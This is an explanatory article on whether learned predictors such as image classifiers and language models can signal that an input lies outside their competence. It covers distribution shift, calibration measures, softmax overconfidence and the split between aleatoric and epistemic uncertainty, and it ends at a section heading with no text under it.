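# Whether Learned Predictors Can Tell When They Are Outside Their Competence

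## What it means for a predictor to be outside its competence

A learned predictor is a system that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data rather than from a programmer. Image classifiers, medical risk scores, spam filters and large language models are all learned predictors. Each is reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others, and the output often looks much the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore asked whether the predictor, or a component attached to it, can warn that an output is unreliable. They study the problem under several names, including uncertainty quantification, out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction. Researchers working on language models also use "metacognition", a term from psychology, for a system's assessment of its own knowledge or ability.

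Saying that a predictor "knows" its limits is shorthand for saying that some number computed alongside its answer tends to differ between inputs it handles well and inputs it handles badly.

### The training distribution and three ways to leave it

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard setting, in which a learning algorithm receives pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as photographs and the names of what they show. The usual assumption is that every pair is an independent draw from one unknown probability distribution, the training distribution. A loss function scores how bad each wrong output is, and the algorithm searches for a rule with a low average loss on the examples. That average estimates the loss on future inputs, provided they come from the same distribution. But it doesn't show how reliable a particular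 prediction is, which, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, is what a patient wants to know about her own test result.

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the inputs in use. Inputs from the original process are in-distribution, and inputs from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not how they should be labeled. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

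Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes that the training data never contained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the cat-and-dog classifier receiving a picture of an airplane, which it can only mislabel as a cat or a dog.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. The textbook chapter gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the right name for the same drink depends on the region.

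A real shift often changes both the inputs a model receives and what those inputs indicate. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems to flag patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital's committee on clinical AI switched it off because of spurious alerts. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), COVID-19 had changed the patient population and what a fever indicated about bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. These counts do not show how many alerts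 were false, since the patients who remained in hospital may have been sicker.

A warning signal based only on inputs cannot detect every concept shift. Suppose, as the textbook chapter does, that the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same while all the labels swap. The inputs are statistically identical before and after the change, so detecting it requires new labels or some other feedback about results.

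### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A predictor's domain of competence is the set of inputs on which its error stays below a stated tolerance, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data. For classifiers, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses the strictest version, the set of inputs that the model labels correctly, and calls it the model's scope. A scope is specific to one model, because a different network trained on the same data will usually make different mistakes.

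Where the output is a quantity and not a class, someone has to choose the tolerance. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, work on models that predict the properties of materials, and hold that a model's domain has no unique definition. They try four:

- chemical similarity to the training materials
- a small error on a single material
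- a small error across a group of materials
- accurate uncertainty estimates across a group

The group definitions use more than one prediction because a single prediction can be close to the truth by luck. The strict definition for classifiers has the same problem, since it counts a lucky guess as competence.

A predictor can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. No particular brightness marks where "out of distribution" begins, and at twice the brightness most answers are still right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that a network misread, one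 as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. The CIFAR-10 network even mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary test photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary ImageNet test photograph, wrongly labelled "stone wall" with 88% confidence |
| Unfamiliar input | A photograph of a cat at twice the usual brightness, still labelled "cat" | An airplane, labelled "dog" by a classifier that has only "cat" and "dog" to choose from |

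Many results from current language models fall in the lower left cell, where the task is unfamiliar but the model succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles designed to be new to the systems that attempt them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard test set-up. If it had refused every unfamiliar task, it would have had none of those successes.

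Guérin and colleagues tested how well such a rule would work in image classification. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the true origin of every image, so that it rejected all the OOD images and accepted all the others. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught, across 27 OOD data sets and two network architectures. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, so in most cases it missed more than 7%. The missed errors were all on familiar inputs. The detector did worse when the OOD images were brightened, blurred or pixelated, or had small alterations designed to fool the network. In those tests it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The exact percentages depend on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test, but a better novelty detector would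 not catch the missed errors, because the simulated one was already perfect.

### Unusual, wrong and costly

A system might detect three different things: that the input is unusual, that its answer is probably wrong, and that acting on a wrong answer would be harmful. For example, a phone app that names mushrooms from photographs may correctly name a distinctive species in a picture taken by torchlight, even if the picture is unlike anything in its training data. The app may also give the wrong name to a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible one, even when the picture is an ordinary one taken in clear daylight. That wrong name is harmless in the caption of a holiday photograph, but it may kill someone who relies on it when cooking dinner.

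Whether to act on a prediction depends on the loss from a wrong answer as well as the probability of a right one. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong one loses L units, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The average gain from acting is then positive only if the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.99 when L = 99, so a trustworthy confidence of 0.95 is high enough to act on in the first case but not in the second. Photographs paired with the names of mushrooms contain no information about L, so it has to come from another source.

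Medical practice already separates these questions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that assessments focus on discrimination and calibration, both defined below, and on clinical utility, meaning whether using the model leads to better decisions on average.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes adding a third kind of monitor to two established ones. The established monitors check whether the input is plausible for the aircraft's operating conditions and whether the network's outputs look atypical or inconsistent. The third would check whether the network's internal representation contains the features that its final stage relies on. Those features can be missing even when the camera image looks valid and the network gives an answer with high confidence, and the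 first two monitors may then raise no alarm.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A predictor's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. An image classifier usually assigns a probability to every class, and its confidence is the largest of these. A language model can also state its confidence as a percentage in its reply.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the predictor is right at that confidence. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Perfect calibration requires this at every level:

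P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can check every value of p, so the common measure sorts predictions into bins, for instance from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins with each weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ total number) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

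Zero is the best score. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive.

A low ECE is easy to get. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a predictor that always returns the overall frequency of each class, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated but useless. Such a predictor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences,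 so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

Two hypothetical predictors show how far the measures can diverge. Each answers ten questions and gets six right. Predictor A, based on an example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
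|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.60 each time | 0.60 each time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Predictor B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

For A, average confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which counts as half a win, so its AUROC is 0.5. All of B's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE and overconfidence are both 0.35. But the right answer has the higher score in 23 of B's 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The exception is the pair with the right answer at 0.94 and the wrong one at 0.95.

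B is more useful than A, even though its stated probabilities are badly off. A user who accepts only B's answers with a confidence above 0.955 keeps five of the six right answers and rejects all four wrong ones. B is also easier to correct, because someone with labelled examples can map its scores to accurate probabilities without changing their order. Such a mapping can't help A, which gives every answer the same score and so leaves the user to accept all of its answers or none.

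Confidence signals in practice fall between these extremes. For language models answering factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining the questions it is least confident about, the model has to give up 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Other score distributions with the same AUROC would give somewhat different losses, but the simulation shows that even a well-calibrated model can have to give up many correct answers to avoid errors.

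Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate novelty detectors, where it instead means the chance that an OOD input gets a higher novelty score than an in-distribution one. A detector could separate cartoons from photographs almost perfectly without helping to predict which cartoons the classifier will get wrong.

### Judging new inputs with machinery fitted to old ones

The central difficulty is that any method for detecting unfamiliar inputs must itself be fitted to the training data. A predictor computes its confidence using weights learned from that data. A novelty detector typically compares an input with the training data, often using features that the predictor learned from the same data.

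Li and colleagues explain how a network can be confidently wrong about a class it never saw in training. Training a network to separate cars from trucks rewards features that help tell them apart, so it does not reward a feature for fur. If a picture of a dog then triggers some of the features that mark a truck, the network may answer "truck" with high confidence. The information that would have exposed the mistake may never have reached the layer that a detector examines.

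Correcting the confidence scores beforehand does not remove the problem, because the correction is fitted to old data. Ovadia and colleagues adjusted networks' confidence scores using held-out examples from the training distribution and got good calibration on familiar test images, but the calibration error grew considerably as they distorted the images more strongly. Adding a second model to judge the first has a similar weakness, because the second model is also a learned predictor with its own domain of competence. Schultz and colleagues build one that classifies inputs as inside or outside the first model's domain, and they set its cutoff using cases where the first model's errors are known.

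A predictor may still be able to warn that it is outside its competence. Li and colleagues stress that a dog is clearly distinguishable from a truck, but training a network only on vehicles doesn't require it to learn the difference. The textbook chapter notes that algorithms can detect some shifts, and even correct for them, under restricted assumptions about how the data may change. Whether a given signal works therefore depends largely on the assumptions behind it about how new inputs relate to old ones, and on how often those assumptions hold in use.

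## Why neural networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest candidate for a warning signal is the confidence that a neural network computes along with its answer. It requires no extra computation, and on familiar inputs it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But on unfamiliar inputs, confidence can stay high even when accuracy falls sharply. The formula used to compute it is part of the reason.

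### Softmax compares the classes with one another

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, the score (or logit). The softmax function converts the scores f_1 to f_K into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(f_k) ÷ (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K)).

The results are all positive and add up to 1. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

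Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 20 and 15 give the top class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 1 and −4. The second input may contain much weaker evidence for either class, but softmax discards that information. It also assigns no probability to "none of these", so the probabilities add up to 100% even when every available class is wrong. High confidence therefore means that the network's features favor one class over the others, which can happen with an input unlike anything in the training data.

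Training tends to widen the gaps. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Even after the network classifies an example correctly, widening the gap lowers this loss, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were among the factors that affected calibration.

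The pattern persists in newer models. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed two image classifiers and the language model Llama3-8B through training. In all three, calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. In one image classifier, the pictures given low confidence early on ended up with almost the same confidence as the rest.

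### Confidence far from the training data

For a large group of networks, there is a proof that confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far enough away from the data. It comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The other steps in these networks mostly multiply by fixed weights and add constants. As long as the same units are switched on, the whole network therefore amounts to one linear formula, in which the score of class k is

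f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.

Here x is the list of numbers that make up the input, v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. These patterns divide the space of all inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants. Every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

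The theorem has one condition: within a region, no two classes may have identical weights. Given that, multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α drives the confidence in some class towards 1. "Almost any" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of inputs. The proof has four steps:

1. The points αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. A ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region forever.
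2. In that final region the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which is a straight line in α with slope v_k · x.
3. Because the classes have different weights, one class has a steeper slope than all the others for almost every x.
4. The gap between that class and each of the others then grows without limit as α grows, and softmax turns unlimited gaps into a confidence that approaches 1.

If two classes had identical weights in the final region, the gap between their scores would stay constant along the ray, and the confidence could remain split between them. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network. Even then, the theorem would fail only for inputs in that region.

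A two-class example shows how quickly the effect can set in. Suppose that the gap is zero at some starting point and grows by 0.5 for every unit of distance:

| Distance | Gap between the scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

From distance 2 to distance 20, the network extends the straight line it fitted near the training data. Softmax converts the line's height into near-certainty, although the added distance provides no new evidence about the class.

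A network can use softmax and still become uncertain far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centered on the training examples, and every bump fades with distance. Far from the data, all the scores are close to zero and therefore close to each other. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence in each of the K classes then approaches 1/K. They describe finding a class of neural networks with the same guarantee as an important open problem.

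### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem describes a limit and gives no distance at which confidence becomes high. It applies to piecewise linear networks. The proof does not extend to transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image models, because they multiply computed values by one another. Pixels also have a minimum and maximum brightness, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a cat.

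Hein and colleagues tested whether the limit on pixel values prevents high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced all the pixels back into the valid range, each of the four networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

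Ordinary photographs of things a network was not trained to classify had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on photographs of objects from other classes. Confidence separated the test images from the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but a cutoff low enough to accept 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

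They also tried a repair. They added noise images to the training data and trained the network to split its confidence evenly among the classes, both on those images and on the close variants that misled it most. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but on the photographs of other objects it stayed at 76%. The repair thus helped least where the new images most resembled the training images. The theorem also still applied, since multiplying noise images by a median factor of 45 produced 99.9% confidence.

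### Temperature scaling and the 2019 benchmark

Since overconfidence comes from gaps that are too large, one remedy is to shrink them. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. The developer chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on held-out examples. Setting T = 2 shrinks a gap of 5 to 2.5 and lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

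T is a single number fitted to familiar examples, so it can't show whether a particular new input is unusual. In the two-class example above, setting T = 2 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.3% from distance 10 to distance 20.

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues measured how well temperature scaling and several alternatives work as inputs change. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 altered versions of each. They also tested the methods on rotated digits, newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics, and 37 million records of online advertisements in which they randomly replaced a growing share of the categories.

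They compared the plain network and temperature scaling with methods that average over many predictions. Dropout switches off random units and averages the results of repeated runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities from separately trained networks, here ten. Variational inference, a Bayesian method, replaces each weight with a probability distribution. They also applied dropout and variational inference to the last layer alone, which takes less computation.

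Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method. The table gives the median ECE across the altered data sets, followed by the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
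| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but it helped less where the error was larger. For CIFAR-10 it removed about 60% of the error at the median and less than 40% at the upper quartile. On the advertising data it made calibration worse.

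Ensembles ranked first on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. But dropout had the lowest calibration error on the advertising data, and variational inference did best on the digit data, though it was hard to get working on larger problems.

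Ovadia and colleagues ran a test on bacterial DNA that mixed sequences from the 10 classes used in training with sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Newer image models and the role of size

The 2019 benchmark used convolutional networks called ResNets, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, with more favorable results. Two newer designs that don't rely on convolutions, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were the best calibrated. Their calibration also deteriorated more slowly as corruption increased, and they remained the best calibrated on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes and on photographs chosen because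 an older network misclassified them.

The study by Minderer and colleagues complicates the idea that bigger networks are more overconfident. Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher calibration error on familiar images. Under strong corruption, the larger models were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining (training on a large general collection before training on the task itself) explained the differences between families. When the researchers raised the number of pretraining images for one network from 1.3 million to 300 million, its calibration error on familiar images after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185.

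Such comparisons depend on how researchers measure calibration. ECE varies with the number of bins, and Minderer and colleagues show that changing this number can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration among their ResNets. Small differences in ECE may also matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two models on a task where the user can reject a prediction for a fixed penalty. One model's error rate was 0.08 lower, and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%.

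### Large pretrained models under shift

Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support this optimism. Models with extensive pretraining are often better calibrated under distribution shift than models without it, but the advantage does not hold in every field or for every kind of shift, and models still make confident errors under strong shifts.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest favorable evidence. The team trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new mammography scanner, a different staining procedure for tissue samples or a new location for wildlife cameras. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A further experiment showed that the gain came from pretraining,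 not model size. This is compatible with the result of Minderer and colleagues, because they compared smaller and larger amounts of pretraining, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

Temperature scaling gave better calibration under shift when photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, were added to the set used for choosing T. This helped even on medical tasks that have nothing to do with textures, but on several data sets it worsened calibration on familiar images. Ensembles of three pretrained models gave the best results overall, though adding the texture photographs often made them worse.

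A model can also have a low calibration error under shift by accident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, for example, is right 86.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.094. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in these models, as it does in older ones, but because they start out underconfident, this at first reduces their calibration error. On a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs, the ECE of the three models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

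Temperature scaling can remove this margin of safety. It raises an underconfident model's confidence on familiar images to match its accuracy, which leaves nothing to offset the effect of a shift. On images with the two strongest levels of corruption, it increased EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. The favorable pattern also did not hold in medical imaging. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as in older networks. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, not from the networks' design.

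The worst results are for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Most were pretrained, about half of them on satellite or aerial images. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Average accuracy was 0.84 on clear images, 0.34 under moderate artificial cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, where ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Low accuracy is expected under full cloud cover, which may hide everything that identifies the scene, but a useful confidence signal would have fallen along with accuracy.

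The standard corrections did little. Lehmann and colleagues chose T on clear images, and under moderate cloud the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat, but all five shared one encoder, so this was a weaker test than the one in 2019. A Bayesian classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to almost nothing as the cloud thickened.

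Good calibration on clear images also did not predict good calibration under cloud. The 16 encoders' calibration rankings in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Minderer and colleagues had found that the best-calibrated ImageNet models stayed among the best under distribution shift, but this result shows that the pattern does not hold everywhere.

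The satellite-trained encoders were more overconfident under shift than encoders trained on everyday photographs. The satellite images may not be the cause, because the two groups also differed in architecture, size and training method. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that differs from the one in the ReLU theorem. The satellite-trained encoders' features changed less when the images were corrupted (a similarity score of 0.82 between clear and corrupted images, against 0.61 for the photograph-trained encoders). If the features hardly change, the classifier on top gets nearly the same input and stays about as confident. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

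Language models also use softmax, to assign probabilities to possible next words. These probabilities are distinct from any confidence percentage the model states in its reply. After Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B further on easy multiple-choice science questions, its ECE was 6.5% on questions of that kind, 6.7% on another set of science questions, 18% on harder science questions and 25% on questions about everyday knowledge. They then repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the less confident predictions of an early version of the model. ECE fell to 9% on the harder science questions and 12% on the everyday ones, so part of the overconfidence on new questions came from the way the model was trained.

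## Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

When a classifier gives two classes 50% each, the input may be ambiguous, or the classifier may have learned nothing about inputs of that kind. The confidence score is the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore tried to divide a predictor's uncertainty into a part due to chance and a part due to ignorance. They expected the ignorance part to rise on unfamiliar inputs, where softmax confidence often stays high.

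### Two coins with the same odds

Suppose someone has tossed a coin many thousands of times and knows it is fair. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2. Now suppose the coin comes from a box of bent coins, whose chances of landing heads range evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody has tossed it yet. The probability of heads is again 1/2. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a single probability cannot distinguish the two situations.

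If the next ten tosses give nine heads, the probability of heads for the fair coin is still 1/2, but the best estimate for the bent coin rises to 10/12, or 83%. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and more tosses would not remove it. Much of the uncertainty about the bent coin comes from a lack of knowledge, which more tosses would reduce. This kind is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a purely epistemic example, the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability, but could find the right one in a dictionary.

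Aleatoric uncertainty is a poor warning that an input is unfamiliar because it can also be high on familiar inputs. A model that has learned from a million tosses of a fair coin still gives heads a 50% probability, and no model could do better. Epistemic uncertainty should be low where training data are plentiful and high where they are missing. In an influential 2017 paper on computer vision, Kendall and Gal wrote that only epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs outside the training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) quotes that statement as one of several misleading ideas about the distinction.

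### From engineering to machine learning

The words "aleatory" and "epistemic" first described rival ideas of probability, as a stable frequency and as a degree of belief, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023). Risk analysts later applied them to uncertainty in models. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines an uncertainty in an engineering model as epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. The label thus depends on what the modeler can do as well as on the physical system.

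The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. Wind varies at random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s and narrowed them. Gruber and colleagues explain that the knowledge that could reduce epistemic uncertainty originally included expert judgment, extra variables and a better type of model. Because neural networks can fit almost any relation, researchers came to assume that only the right parameter values were missing, and that more training data would supply them.

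### The entropy formula

The usual way of putting numbers on the two parts starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i).

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a 90/10 prediction has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

A single prediction has only one entropy, so the formula needs several candidate models that all fit the data. In Bayesian statistics these come from the posterior, the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data. For large networks researchers can only approximate the posterior, and they often use an ensemble in its place. The formula is then:

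entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the candidates' predictions + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. If we learned which candidate was right, the remaining uncertainty would be that candidate's own entropy, so the average of these entropies counts as aleatoric. The difference between the total and this average is the mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning the right candidate would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. It counts as epistemic, and it is zero exactly when all the candidates make the same prediction.

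| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two pairs of models have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. The formula attributes about half of that uncertainty to ignorance when the models contradict each other, and all of it to chance when both predict 50/50. In the last pair, both models predict 90/10, so epistemic uncertainty is zero whether or not that prediction is correct.

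### What more data can remove

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the inputs a predictor receives. If the only input is that someone has tossed a fair coin, the predictor can't do better than 50% accuracy, and its one bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Suppose a camera also measures the coin's speed, spin and height as it leaves the hand. If the measurements are precise enough, mechanics determines how the coin lands, and little of the uncertainty is due to chance. But a predictor trained on only a few measured throws hasn't learned how the measurements determine the result, so its uncertainty is now mostly epistemic.

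Gruber and colleagues use a die to show that whether randomness is irreducible can depend on the chosen model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra inputs generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a relation between more variables takes more data to learn. Aleatoric uncertainty may still have a lower limit. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes randomness that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model, as with a die, from randomness that is part of the underlying physical theory.

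An unsuitable type of model can also cause errors. As the spin of a coin increases, the result alternates between heads and tails. A model whose predicted chance of heads can only rise or only fall with spin will keep making errors, however many throws it learns from. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about how to classify such errors. Some call them aleatoric because more data would not remove them, and others call them epistemic because a better type of model would.

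Even with the inputs and the type of model fixed, it matters where the new data come from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a construction that amounts to this example. A factory makes red coins, which are always fair, and blue coins, which land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on which of two equally likely settings a machine is on. All the training data are tosses of red coins, and the task is to predict the toss of a blue one.

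The two candidate models for the blue coin are the 90/10 and 10/90 models in the first row of the table, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. A million red tosses would leave it unchanged because they contain no information about the setting, but a few blue tosses would remove most of it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be defined both as the mutual information and as the part that more training data would remove. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. An unfamiliar input can easily involve the third.

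The example also shows how an ensemble can miss ignorance altogether. Young trained eight small networks across many versions of a problem like this, with each setting equally common. The best single prediction is then 50/50, and every network converged on it. The formula then assigns all the uncertainty to chance, as in the second row of the table. Disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty remained 0.53 bits. A calibration test would not detect the problem, because a 50/50 prediction is right half the time across such cases.

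In practice, networks often learn from one fixed data set, which many different solutions may fit. Young shows that for linear models in this situation, disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses, so the disagreement can be far too high or far too low.

### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

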